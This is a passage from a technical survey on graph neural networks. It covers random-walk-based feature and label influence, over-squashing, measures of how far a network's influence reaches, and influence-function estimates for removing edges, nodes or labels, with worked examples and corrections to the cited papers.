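where $N(x)$ contains $x$ and its neighbours and $d_x$ is their number. Differentiating this layer gives one term for each node in $N(x)$. Each term contains the factor $1/d_x$, the weight matrix $W_l$, and a 0 or 1 for every ReLU unit, depending on whether the unit is active. Repeating this through all $k$ layers turns the Jacobian into a sum over all $k$-step walks from $x$ to $y$. Averaging over the activations then gives

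$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}}\right] = \rho \; W_k \cdots W_1 \sum_{\text{walks } x \to y} \; \prod_{v} \frac{1}{d_v},$$

where the product runs over the nodes that the walk leaves, one per step. A random walk at $v$ picks any particular neighbour with probability $1/d_v$, so the sum is the probability of being at $y$ after $k$ steps. Everything in front of the sum is the same for every $y$ and cancels in the normalisation.

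With two layers in the example, a walk from node 2 can end at node 1 in two ways. It can move to node 1 and stay there, with probability $\frac13 \cdot \frac12 = \frac16$, or stay at node 2 and then move, with probability $\frac13 \cdot \frac13 = \frac19$. The total is 5/18. By symmetry, the walk ends at node 3 with the same probability, so the distribution over nodes 1, 2 and 3 is (5/18, 8/18, 5/18).

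An averaging model without nonlinearities, such as this one, follows the random walk exactly, with no assumption about activations. The original GCN weighting changes the probabilities, but Xu and colleagues call the difference small, especially when $x$ and $y$ have similar numbers of neighbours. The difference is visible on three nodes, where one layer gives node 2 the distribution (0.36, 0.29, 0.36), so its own feature has the least influence instead of an equal share.

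For a network with ReLU units, the proof also doesn't match the definition of the score. The score takes absolute values of the derivatives, but the proof averages the derivatives first. If two routes contribute +1 and −1 to a derivative and each is independently active half the time, the average derivative is 0 but the average absolute value is 1/2. *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation* (Wang and Leskovec, 2020) avoids the problem by defining feature influence as the size of the expected Jacobian, which is the quantity in the proof.

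Xu and colleagues checked the theorem by visually comparing the influence distributions of trained GCNs with random-walk distributions starting from the same nodes. The two looked similar, but the comparison covered only selected nodes. For networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the influence distributions resembled those of "lazy" random walks, which are more likely to stay at the current node.

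### Collapse on well-connected graphs

As a random walk gets longer, where it ends depends less on where it started. In the example, walks from all three nodes approach the distribution (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), in which each node's probability is proportional to the number of nodes it averages over. After two layers, the distribution for walks from node 2 is close to this limit, while the distribution for walks from node 1, at the end of the path, is still (5/12, 5/12, 1/6).

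How fast this happens depends on the graph. In an expander, a graph that is well connected everywhere even if it has few edges, a random walk becomes almost uniform after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a GNN with that many layers, each node's representation depends almost equally on all the other nodes and retains little information about the node itself. Walks spread slowly in tree-like regions. Many social networks have a dense core and tree-like outskirts, so no single number of layers suits all their nodes. In a Google Plus network that Xu and colleagues use as an illustration, a walk from the core quickly covers almost the whole graph. A walk from the outskirts stays among a few nodes until it reaches the core after about five steps, then spreads suddenly.

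Jumping knowledge networks pass the representations from every layer directly to a final step that combines them. Concatenation combines the layers in the same way for every node. Taking the largest value of each entry across layers, or a weighted average with weights computed for each node, lets different nodes use neighbourhoods of different sizes. When the final step takes the largest value, the expected influence is a mixture of random walks of different lengths, in proportions that depend on the node.

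In a three-node example, each node keeps the larger of its values from layers 1 and 2. Node 2 has the values 2 and 5/3, so it keeps layer 1 and its influence distribution comes from one-step walks. Node 3 has the values 1 and 3/2, so it keeps layer 2 and its influence distribution comes from two-step walks. The choice depends only on which value is larger, so any connection between large values and useful neighbourhoods has to come from training.

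The gains in accuracy were uneven. On Cora, the best GCN had two layers and reached 88.2% accuracy, while the best jumping knowledge network had six layers and reached 89.6%, over three random splits. On a set of protein interaction graphs, adding the technique to GraphSAGE raised the F1 score from 0.690 to 0.818, but a stronger base model gained at most 0.008. Wang and Leskovec later tested the concatenation version and found it slightly better than a GCN on Cora and Citeseer and worse on three other networks. That version can't adapt to individual nodes, so their test doesn't show whether adaptive ranges help.

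### Label influence

Label propagation is an older method that predicts labels from the graph, without features or trained weights. In each round, every node takes the average of its neighbours' labels, and then the labelled nodes return to their known values. Wang and Leskovec define the label influence of a labelled node $b$ on an unlabelled node $a$ as the derivative $\partial y_a^{(k)} / \partial y_b$ after $k$ rounds.

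In the example, label propagation starts node 2's label at 0 and repeatedly replaces it with the average of all three nodes' labels. The influence of node 1's label on node 2's is 1/3 after one round and 4/9 after two, and it approaches 1/2. Node 3's label has the same influence. The trained model weights the two labels unequally, predicting $\frac23 y_1 + \frac13 y_3$ at node 2. Label propagation has no parameters to learn, so its derivative captures the full effect of changing a label. For a trained network, a label's effect is its training influence.

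Wang and Leskovec connect label influence to normalised feature influence $\tilde I_f$ through

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_l(a, b; k)\big] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta^j \, \tilde I_f(a, b; j),$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of nodes without labels. Both quantities add up walks from $a$ to $b$. Label influence includes walks of every length up to $k$, since $b$'s label enters again in each round. But a label can travel only through unlabelled nodes, because a labelled node discards whatever reaches it. The powers of $\beta$ stand for the chance that a walk meets no labelled node before $b$.

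As before, the theorem assumes that all ReLU units have equal activation probabilities, and it also assumes that each node is labelled independently of the others. Even then, the powers of $\beta$ are only approximate. The walk starts at $a$, which is unlabelled by definition, so the formula has one factor of $\beta$ too many. It also multiplies by $\beta$ again when a walk returns to the same node, although whether that node is labelled can't change between visits. After one round on three nodes, the exact label influence is 1/3, but the formula gives 1/9. With Cora's usual 140 labels, $\beta$ is 0.95 and the extra factor hardly matters, but Wang and Leskovec trained on 60% of the nodes, which makes $\beta$ 0.4.

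They used the connection to design a model that learns edge weights. Ideally, a node's features would strongly influence the representations of other nodes in its class, but optimising this directly requires Jacobians that are impractically large when nodes have many features. The model instead adjusts the weights so that label propagation predicts the known labels well, and uses the same weights in a GCN. On five networks, it was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary GCN and took 9.2% longer to train. The formula's errors don't affect these results because training never evaluates it.

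### Over-squashing as a vanishing Jacobian

The sum over walks also yields a bound that requires no assumption about activations. Let $w$ be the most that any of the weight matrices can stretch a vector. ReLU derivatives are at most 1, so

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}} \right\| \le w^k \, P_k(x \to y),$$

where $P_k(x \to y)$ is the probability that a $k$-step random walk from $x$ ends at $y$. If few walks lead from $x$ to $y$, the Jacobian is close to zero and $y$'s features barely affect $x$'s representation. This is over-squashing. Larger weights can raise the bound, but they raise it for nearby nodes by the same factor.

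In a tree where every node has three neighbours, 1,536 nodes lie exactly ten hops from any given node, and information from all of them has to pass through three edges into one vector. Only one ten-step walk leads to each of them, with probability $4^{-10}$, less than one in a million. According to *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025), Alon and Yahav introduced the problem in 2020, and later sensitivity analyses tied it to small influence scores between poorly connected nodes. Common remedies shorten the distances, for example by adding edges or a virtual node linked to every other node.

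A small Jacobian for distant nodes is consistent with over-squashing but doesn't prove that a bottleneck is the cause, as Bianchi (2026) points out in *Reachability Is Not Enough*. The network may simply have learned to ignore those nodes, which is correct if the task is local.

### Measuring the range of a network

To find out how far a network's influence extends, Bamberger and colleagues start with linear maps, in which node $v$ affects the output at node $u$ with strength $L_{uv}$. They require a measure of range at $u$ to meet four conditions:

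- Only effects on $u$ count.
- A single effect of strength 1 from distance $r$ has range $r$.
- The ranges of effects from different nodes add up.
- Multiplying all effects by a constant multiplies the range by its absolute value.

Only $\rho_u = \sum_v |L_{uv}| \, d(u,v)$ satisfies all four conditions, where $d(u,v)$ is the distance between nodes $u$ and $v$. For a neural network, derivatives replace $L_{uv}$.

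This total grows with the number of effects, so ten neighbours at distance 1 give a range of 10. Bamberger and colleagues therefore prefer a normalised range, and replace the last two conditions with a rule for weighted sums of maps. As printed, the rule contradicts itself, because there are several ways to write one map as a weighted sum and they give different ranges. Limiting it to maps of equal total strength removes the contradiction. The result is the average distance under the influence distribution:

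$$\hat\rho_u = \sum_v I_u(v) \, d(u,v).$$

With one layer, node 2 in the example has a range of 2/3 of a hop. A second layer lowers this to 5/9 because more walks return to the middle node, but it raises the range of the two end nodes from 1/2 to 3/4.

For predictions about whole graphs, measuring how two nodes interact requires second derivatives, because first derivatives show only how each node affects the output. Second derivatives take a lot of computation for large graphs, and Bamberger and colleagues mostly used the node representations from just before the network merges them.

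They first trained linear GCNs on a synthetic task with a known range of 1.33. Deeper networks came closer to this value and had lower error. The range of a good model can therefore indicate the range of its task, at least where the model solves the task almost perfectly. They then examined the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a standard test for models meant to use distant information. These are the average ranges, in hops, of a GCN and of GPS, a model that combines message passing with attention between all pairs of nodes:

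| | VOCSuperpixels (image regions) | Peptides-func (molecules) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN range | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| GPS range | 9.15 | 19.08 |
| Average distance between nodes | 10.74 | 20.89 |
| More accurate model | GPS | GCN |

Across six architectures, longer range was associated with better results on VOCSuperpixels and worse results on the peptide tasks. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the peptide tasks may be less long-range than researchers had assumed. This evidence is only suggestive because the architectures differ in more than range. GPS's range is also close to the average distance between nodes on both datasets, which is what nearly uniform attention would produce. However, in a separate test on Cora, a graph transformer that relies on attention alone started with a long range and learned a range of about one hop, which counts against the idea that models with attention are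 long-range whatever the task.

The ranges depend heavily on the distance measure. With resistance distance, which shrinks when several paths connect two nodes, all the ranges on VOCSuperpixels fall below 1.

### Why reach does not show use

A network with 20 rounds of message passing can draw on nodes 20 hops away. Bianchi tests whether networks do so. He defines the "realised range" as the smallest radius that contains a fraction $q$ of the influence. For $q = 0.9$, this is 1 hop for node 2 of the example and, with two layers, 2 hops for node 1. He then compares the distances that influence comes from with those the architecture allows and those the task requires.

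In his Marked PathCopy task, a path contains a marked source with one of five labels, a marked query node and three distractors with unrelated labels. The network must reproduce the source's label at the query. Training used distances of 2 to 10 hops, and all the models below had at least 99.6% test accuracy at each of them. Guessing gives 20%. At longer distances, accuracy in per cent over five runs was:

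| Model | Reach | 15 hops | 20 hops | 21 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | 20 hops | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 hops | 99.7 | 95.4 | 20.0 |
| Tikhonov GNN | Whole graph | 97.7 | 30.1 | 24.4 |
| GraphGPS | Whole graph | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Stable-ChebNet failed exactly where its reach ended. GatedGCN failed well within its reach, as did three other models with a reach of 20 hops. The Tikhonov network also failed, although its reach has no limit.

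Bianchi then changed the inputs of the trained networks. Changing the label of a source 15 hops away never changed GatedGCN's prediction, so the network was not using the source. Moving the query to within 10 hops of the source on the same graph restored correct answers, so the cause was the distance, not the size of the test graphs. Reach only guarantees that a route exists, and training on short distances did not require GatedGCN to preserve a signal over longer ones.

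Even in a network that spreads information evenly, most of a node's influence falls well short of the maximum distance it could reach. A random walk on a path typically ends only about $\sqrt{T}$ hops from its start after $T$ steps, because it keeps reversing direction. Networks that repeatedly average with non-negative weights therefore need about four times as many rounds to double the range of this influence. With filters that combine positive and negative terms, the number of rounds can grow roughly in proportion to the range.

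Average error can be low even when a model misses distant information. In another task, less than 2% of the target's squared response came from more than 20 hops away. A 20-hop polynomial filter missed all of this part, but its overall normalised error was only 0.0275.

A long realised range doesn't prove that a model uses distant nodes well, either. When Bianchi stopped the Tikhonov network's equation solver after 5 iterations instead of 30, the network's error and measured range both rose sharply. On a set of weighted-averaging tasks, GatedGCN did best when the average covered only nodes within two hops, while models with unlimited reach did best on the two weighting rules that included distant nodes.

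For real molecules the required distances are unknown, so Bianchi used a test that doesn't need derivatives. He found pairs of atoms in different molecules whose surroundings were identical within two, three or four bonds, and tested whether trained networks could identify the atom with the larger charge. Removing everything outside the matched surroundings makes the inputs for the two atoms identical, so the score is 50%. With the complete molecules, the best model, GRIT, scored 69%. This shows directly that the rest of the molecule helped, although only 240 pairs had a large enough difference in charge to be included.

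### Discrete features, saturated units and cancelling signs

A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but many node features can't change by a small amount. For example, a feature may record whether a word occurs in a Cora document, or whether an atom is carbon or nitrogen. The peptide datasets store atoms as integer codes, so Bamberger and colleagues converted each code into a one-hot vector to make the derivative computable, but replacing one atom with another is still a large change. Bianchi instead defines the influence of a discrete feature as the average change in the output when another permitted value replaces it.

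The two definitions can rank nodes differently. Suppose features in the example can only be 0, 2 or 4, and the representation of node 2 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 1)$, which equals 1. All three derivatives are 1/3. But setting node 1's feature to 0 lowers the representation by 1, while setting node 3's feature to 0 lowers it by only 2/3.

Saturated units cause a more serious failure. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 3)$, the input to the ReLU is −1, so the representation and all its derivatives are zero, and the influence distribution is 0/0, which is undefined. Changing node 2's feature from 0 to 4 would raise $z_2$ to 10/3 and activate the unit. No permitted change to node 1 or node 3 alone would activate it, so a measure based on finite changes attributes all the influence to node 2. Bianchi records an output with no measured influence as a separate case instead of assigning it a range.

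Derivatives with opposite signs can cancel in several places. For example, if node 2's representation has the two entries $z_2$ and $-z_2$, their derivatives with respect to $x_1$ are 1/3 and −1/3. Xu and colleagues intend to add the absolute values, which gives 2/3, but their printed formula for the distribution adds the entries without absolute values, which gives 0.

Cancellation within a single entry, by contrast, can correctly produce a score of zero. Let $z_2^{(1)}$ and $z_2^{(2)}$ be node 2's values after one and two rounds of averaging. The combination $5 z_2^{(1)} - 6 z_2^{(2)}$ has derivative $\frac53 - 6 \cdot \frac{5}{18} = 0$ with respect to $x_1$, so the output doesn't depend on node 1, even though the random walk reaches node 1. The score can also mislead about joint changes. If an output equals $x_1 - x_3$, both nodes have high influence, but raising both features by the same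 amount leaves the output unchanged.

### What the measures cost

One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output entry with respect to every input feature of every node. One Cora document with seven class scores therefore needs seven passes. Scoring every pair of documents takes 18,956 passes and involves about 74 billion derivatives, although most are zero in a shallow network. On the benchmark tasks, Bamberger and colleagues reduced the work by sampling half of the output nodes, half of the input features and half of the output entries, which cuts the Jacobian to an eighth of its size. They kept all the input nodes because dropping some biased the range. Even so, graphs with more than about 256 nodes could exceed the memory of a 24-gigabyte GPU.

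Other researchers replace the Jacobian with a measure that takes less computation. *BANGS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses personalised PageRank, a random walk that returns to its starting node with a fixed probability at each step. These returns make the limit depend on the starting node, because a plain walk on a connected graph has the same limit wherever it starts. *BANGS* describes personalised PageRank as the limit of the random-walk theorem for infinitely many layers, but the theorem doesn't include returns.

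Eskandari, Anand and colleagues (2026) say that calculating this influence directly is often intractable, so in *InfGraND* they instead use the cosine similarity between one node's original features and another's features after two rounds of averaging. This is a looser substitute because two documents with the same words can have a high similarity even when no path connects them and their true feature influence is zero.

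In this table $c$ is the number of entries in a representation and $k$ the number of layers or rounds.

| Measure | Computation | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of all nodes on one node | $c$ backward passes | Trained network, features and graph |
| Normalised range | The same for every sampled node, plus distances between nodes | Trained network, features and graph |
| Finite changes to one node | One forward pass per changed value, covering all outputs | Trained network, features, graph and permitted values |
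| Random-walk distribution of one node | $k$ multiplications by the sparse averaging matrix | Graph only |
| Label influence of one node | $k$ rounds of label propagation | Graph and the set of labelled nodes |

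## Estimating the effect of removing a node or an edge

Feature influence keeps the trained parameters fixed, so it can't estimate what a model would have learned from a graph with one node or edge fewer. The ordinary influence function can't either, because it removes a single term from the training loss, while deleting a node or edge usually changes many terms.

### Why removing one loss term is not enough

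An edge has no loss term of its own, so deleting it affects training through the averaged features $z_k$ of labelled nodes nearby. The deletion stops messages along that edge and also changes the weights of other edges. In the GCN's averaging matrix, the edge between nodes $i$ and $k$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_k}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, including itself. If node $i$ loses an edge and $d_i$ falls from 4 to 3, the weight of its edge to a neighbour with $d_k = 4$ rises from 0.25 to 0.29. The weights of all other remaining edges at both ends of the deleted edge also rise.

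Removing an edge can affect any node within $K$ hops of either end after $K$ rounds of averaging. Deleting a node can affect everything within $K+1$ hops of it, because each of its neighbours loses an edge and so weights its other edges differently.

The formula for independent examples accounts for none of these effects because it assumes that removing one example leaves the other examples' loss terms unchanged. It therefore assigns zero influence to an unlabelled node.

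### Swapping old representations for new ones

Chen and colleagues presented a solution for SGC at the ICLR conference in 2023. SGC's averaged features contain no learned weights, so one can compute them for the edited graph without retraining. If $S'$ is the new averaging matrix, the change in all the representations is

$$\Delta = (S'^K - S^K) X .$$

Let $z'_k = z_k + \delta_k$ be the new representation of node $k$, where $\delta_k$ is its row of $\Delta$. For the training problem, the edit has the same effect as removing an example with features $z_k$ and adding one with features $z'_k$ and the same label. Give this swap a weight $\epsilon$:

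$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon \sum_{k \in V_{\text{train}}} \big[ \ell(z'_k, y_k) - \ell(z_k, y_k) \big].$$

Here $R$ is the average training loss plus the penalty. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original problem and $\epsilon = 1/N$ gives exactly the problem on the edited graph. Differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$, as for a single example, and extrapolating to $1/N$ gives

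$$\Delta\theta_{\text{edge}} \approx -\frac1N H^{-1} \sum_{k \in V_{\text{train}}} \big[ \nabla \ell(z'_k, y_k) - \nabla \ell(z_k, y_k) \big].$$

All the gradients use the old parameters. Training nodes whose representations stay the same contribute nothing to the sum. The estimate uses the exact changes in the representations, however large, and approximates only the model's response to them.

Removing node $i$ deletes all its edges, and if the node has a label, its loss term disappears as well. The estimate then has an extra term:

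$$\Delta\theta_{\text{node}} \approx \frac1N H^{-1} \Big( \mathbf{1}[i \in V_{\text{train}}] \, \nabla \ell(z_i, y_i) - \sum_{k \in V_{\text{train}},\, k \neq i} \big[ \nabla \ell(z'_k, y_k) - \nabla \ell(z_k, y_k) \big] \Big).$$

Some signs here differ from the preprint. Training moves parameters down an example's loss gradient, so removing the example should move them back up, which gives $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ a plus sign. The preprint's edge formula (equation 4) is consistent with this, but its formula for removing a single example (equation 1) and the first term of its node formula (equation 6) have the opposite sign. Equation 6 also includes node $i$ in the sum, an error corrected in a version in the appendix. The printed edge and node formulas also omit the factor $1/N$.

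### Removing nodes 1 and 2 from the example

Suppose we remove node 1 of the three-node example completely. Its own loss term contributes $-\tfrac43 / 6 = -\tfrac29$ to the estimated change in $\theta$. There is no factor $1/N$ because the loss is a sum. With the preprint's sign, this contribution would be $+\tfrac29$, although retraining lowers $\theta$ from $\tfrac16$ to $-\tfrac12$.

The sum over other training nodes is zero because node 3's representation doesn't change. With the GCN's weights, node 3's weight on node 2 would rise from 0.41 to 0.5, but node 3's representation still wouldn't change because node 2's feature is 0.

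Dropping only node 1's label would therefore give the same estimated and retrained $\theta$. But removing the whole node also lowers the test node's representation from 2 to 1, so retraining gives $f(2) = -1/2$, a change of −5/6 instead of −4/3. Written out, the change in the prediction is

$$\underbrace{2 \cdot \left(-\tfrac23\right)}_{\text{new } \theta} + \underbrace{\tfrac16 \cdot (-1)}_{\text{new } z_2} + \underbrace{\left(-\tfrac23\right)(-1)}_{\text{both together}} = -\tfrac43 - \tfrac16 + \tfrac23 = -\tfrac56 .$$

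Dropping the label produces only the first term. The node formula estimates only the change in $\theta$, so getting the prediction on the edited graph also requires recomputing $z_2$. This gives an estimated change of −7/18, less than half the actual change. The shortfall is the leverage error of the ordinary influence function.

Deleting node 2 is a better test of the sum over neighbours. Without this unlabelled node, the representations of nodes 1 and 3 double to 4 and 2. At the old $\theta$, node 1's gradient happens to stay at −4/3, while node 3's rises from 7/6 to 8/3. The estimate is

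$$\Delta\theta \approx -\tfrac16 \left( \tfrac83 - \tfrac76 \right) = -\tfrac14 .$$

Retraining lowers $\theta$ from 1/6 to 2/21, a change of −1/14. The estimate has the right sign but is 3.5 times too large. Removing an ordinary example lowers the curvature, so the estimate tends to be too small. Here the larger representations raise the curvature from 6 to 21, but the formula still divides by 6. A stronger penalty reduces the relative error. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, the estimate is too large by a factor of $(20 + \lambda)/(5 + \lambda)$, which is 3.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.14 for $\lambda = 100$.

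### The error bound

Chen and colleagues also bound the distance between the estimated and retrained parameters. Let $g$ be the sum of gradient differences in the edge formula, and let $C$ limit how fast the loss's second derivatives can change. The full bound for an edge contains the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessians of single training examples, before and after the edit. With softmax and cross-entropy these are zero, because one example's loss is flat in some directions, and the bound reduces to

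$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\lambda^3} \|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda} \|g\| .$$

The proof uses a Newton step, computed with the Hessian of the edited graph, as an intermediate estimate. The first term accounts for the gap between retraining and the Newton step, and the second for the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate. With squared error, $C$ is zero, so the whole error for node 2 above comes from the second gap.

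Both terms shrink when the penalty is stronger or the edit changes the training nodes' gradients less. Deleting a link from a node with many links barely changes that node's average, so the estimate should be more accurate than for a node with two links. Chen and colleagues checked both predictions on Citeseer, a citation network. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence fell as they weakened the penalty. The 10% of edges joining the best-connected nodes had less influence than the others, and their estimates were relatively close to the retrained values.

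However, the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee of accuracy, because even predicting no change would satisfy it. The curvature of the edited problem is at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so retraining can't move the parameters by more than $\|g\|/(N\lambda)$.

### Comparison with retraining on six networks

The main evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Chen and colleagues tested it on Cora, Pubmed, Citeseer, the Wikipedia network Wiki-CS and two Amazon product networks. They removed edges, whole nodes and single loss terms, retrained SGC each time and recorded the change in total loss on held-out nodes. On the three citation networks, the Spearman rank correlations between estimated and actual changes ranged from 0.847 to 0.981. The other networks have between 119,000 and 246,000 edges, too many to retrain SGC after removing each one, so Chen and colleagues sampled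 10,000 edges from each. They report high correlations there too.

Correlations this high for node removal suggest that the code uses the correct signs. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the estimates, so estimates that were all 3.5 times too large could still have a correlation of 1.

They then used the estimates to clean up the graphs. They ranked edges by their effect on validation loss and deleted the most harmful ones, using validation accuracy to decide how many to delete. SGC's test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.0% on Cora, from 78.9% to 79.7% on Pubmed and from 71.9% to 73.7% on Citeseer. These modest gains may come partly from extra labels, since the ranking uses the labels of 500 validation nodes, while Cora has only 140 training labels.

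Chen and colleagues used SGC's influence estimates to choose helpful edges to delete, then measured the accuracy of a separate GCN. Deleting 1% of Pubmed's edges lowered the GCN's accuracy from 79.8% to 69.3%, while two existing attacks lowered it only to 79.4%. Removing 15% of Cora's training nodes, chosen this way, lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 57.9%, compared with 80.2% when the nodes were chosen at random. The most influential edges and nodes for SGC therefore seem to matter to a GCN too, but these results don't show that the estimates accurately predict the size of the effect on a GCN.

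The method is practical because SGC is small. On Cora, SGC has about 10,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 100 million entries and fits in memory. The Hessian has to be inverted only once. Scoring each edge then requires only the new representations near that edge and the old and new gradients of the affected training nodes.

### Unlearning nodes and edges

An estimate of how the parameters would change can also serve as an update. To honour a request for deletion, a company could add the estimated change to its model's parameters instead of retraining. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GIF*, do this for nodes, edges and features. GIF stands for Graph Influence Function, and its update is

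$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1} \Big( \sum_{\text{removed and affected}} \nabla \ell(\text{old graph}) - \sum_{\text{affected}} \nabla \ell(\text{edited graph}) \Big).$$

The sums run over labelled nodes, and the Hessian is that of the summed loss. GIF makes the same swap as Chen and colleagues' method, with consistent signs, but applies it to any GNN by running the trained network on both graphs, even though the derivation still assumes a strictly convex loss. The next section covers its errors on nonlinear networks.

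For a one-layer GCN, Wu and colleagues also give a formula that separates the removed nodes' contribution from that of their neighbours and divides both by the curvature. The formula drops the Hessian terms that link different classes, although they call it a closed-form solution. With two classes and no penalty, dropping them doubles the estimated change. The experiments don't use this formula.

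GIF approximates the inverse Hessian with 100 steps of a recursion like LiSSA's, which requires memory proportional to the number of parameters. These are the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) and running times in seconds after deleting 5% of the edges. CS is a network of computer science co-authors.

| Model and network | F1, retraining | F1, GIF | Time, retraining | Time, GIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
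| SGC, Cora | 0.8236 | 0.8129 | 6.63 | 0.12 |
| SGC, Citeseer | 0.7132 | 0.6892 | 7.16 | 0.12 |
| SGC, CS | 0.9165 | 0.9164 | 58.12 | 0.24 |
| GCN, Cora | 0.8210 | 0.8218 | 6.33 | 0.16 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 0.7318 | 0.6925 | 7.52 | 0.13 |
| GCN, CS | 0.9126 | 0.9137 | 55.95 | 0.26 |

GraphEraser, an earlier method, cuts the graph into pieces, trains a model on each and retrains only the models whose pieces are affected by a removal request. It was slower than GIF and also much less accurate, presumably because the cuts destroy many links. Its F1 score for SGC on Cora was at most 0.37.

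GIF is fast, but a score close to that of retraining is weak evidence that it has removed the data's influence. A method that left the parameters unchanged would also keep its accuracy, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an update could score well because it is too small. Their settings make this plausible, since they recommend a large scaling coefficient to make the recursion converge, and a large coefficient also shortens each step. A coefficient of 1,000 was sufficient for the GCN, but another network needed more than 16,000. (The printed equation multiplies the Hessian by the coefficient, but such values make sense only if it divides.) With the three-node example's curvature of 6, 100 steps complete 46% of the full update for a coefficient of 1,000 and about 4% for 16,000. The real networks have higher curvature in some directions, but in flat directions the recursion will stop just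 as early.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a second test. They inserted false edges between nodes of different classes in Cora, trained on the corrupted graph and then used each method to unlearn those edges. GIF scored about 2% to 5% higher than the ordinary influence function with the GCN, and about 1% to 5% higher with SGC. This is better evidence that the neighbours' terms matter, but the test still measures accuracy rather than distance from the retrained parameters.

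### Edges that interact

Unlearning 5% of a graph's edges and deleting every harmful edge in a ranking both remove edges as a group. Chen and colleagues assume that the influences of individual edges add up. In *RGE*, Song, Kim and Yang (2023) argue that connected edges interact too strongly for this assumption to hold. They found that removing a group of edges attached to the same training node has a very different effect from removing its members individually, so removing several individually harmful edges together can make the model worse.

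Averaging alone can produce this effect. Suppose a training node has feature 0 and its two neighbours each have feature 3, so the average over all three nodes is 2. Deleting either edge lowers the average to 1.5, and deleting both lowers it to 0, a change four times as large. If the validation loss were lowest at an average of 1.5, each edge would look harmful, but deleting both would make the model worse than deleting neither.

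RGE (Repulsive edge Group Elimination) gives priority to removing edges that don't interfere with one another. Song and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on several benchmark datasets. One could also apply the swap formula to a whole group to capture the joint change in the representations, but testing every combination is infeasible, since Cora's 5,429 edges form 14.7 million pairs alone.

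### Finding wrong labels

Influence estimates can also help repair labels instead of edges. Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, assume that many training labels are wrong but that experts have checked a small set of about 50 nodes. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a GNN on the noisy labels.
2. For each training node, estimate how removing it would change the loss on each checked node, using Chen and colleagues' node formula with the sign corrected.
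3. Flag a node as mislabelled if its removal would lower the loss on a large enough share of the checked nodes (at least half), or if the total reduction exceeds a threshold.
4. Give each flagged node the class that the network considers most likely apart from its current label, and train a second network.

The results below are test accuracies (%) for the version that uses the total. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other class at random, and pairwise noise always changes it to the same wrong class. The "best other" column shows the highest score among ten competing methods.

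| Network and noise | Wrong labels | Ordinary GCN | Best other | DeGLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, symmetric | 10% | 84.5 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Cora, symmetric | 30% | 76.5 | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Cora, symmetric | 50% | 59.1 | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| Citeseer, symmetric | 30% | 63.4 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| Citeseer, symmetric | 50% | 48.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Amazon Photo, symmetric | 30% | 84.6 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| Amazon Photo, symmetric | 50% | 75.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
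| Cora, pairwise | 30% | 72.7 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Cora, pairwise | 50% | 43.7 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

DeGLIF clearly beats an ordinary GCN when many labels are wrong, but its lead over the best competitor is usually small. It also has the advantage of using 50 checked labels. Kumar and Hemachandra say existing methods often disregard such labels.

The theory behind DeGLIF only partly supports its relabelling step. Its theorem shows that, to first order, relabelling a flagged node lowers the loss on the checked nodes at least as much as removing it, if the new label gets a reduced weight in training. For example, if the network gives the current label a probability of 0.5 and the next most likely class 0.3, that weight is 0.58. DeGLIF instead gives the new label full weight, which the theorem covers only when there are two classes.

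DeGLIF's choice of what to remove is also questionable. It scores a node by the effect of deleting it and all its edges, but its repair keeps the node and changes only the label. A mislabelled node may have features that help its neighbours, so its score can combine the harm from its label with the benefit from its features. Removing only the label's loss term would match the repair more closely.

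Like the ranking of harmful edges, the method assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. Kumar and Hemachandra tested this by removing groups of nodes, and found a correlation of about 0.76 between predicted and actual changes in loss, even for large groups. For single nodes, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. These results are encouraging given that the GCN may not have fully converged, but the scores for individual nodes still contain considerable error.

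The amount of computation depends on the rule for flagging nodes. On Cora, with 1,208 training nodes and 50 checked nodes, the voting rule requires about 60,000 separate estimates and an inverse-Hessian product for each checked node. Flagging by the total over the checked nodes requires only one such product, because one can add their gradients first. Both rules require training two networks, and the first must have an invertible Hessian.

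## Edge edits when the model is nonlinear and messages are rerouted

The swap formula and GIF assume a convex training problem and estimate only the change in the parameters. The method of Heo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) does not require convexity, includes the effect of rerouted messages, and handles both inserted and deleted edges.

### Two ways an edge affects a prediction

Let $f(\theta, \mathcal{G})$ be the quantity of interest, such as a prediction or a validation loss. Give the edge in question a weight $a$, which is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. The trained network uses this weight when it averages, so $f$ depends on $a$ directly. It also depends on $a$ indirectly, because training on a different graph gives different parameters. The chain rule separates the two:

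$$\frac{df}{da} = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^\top \frac{d\theta}{da}}_{\text{parameter shift}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}}_{\text{propagation change}} .$$

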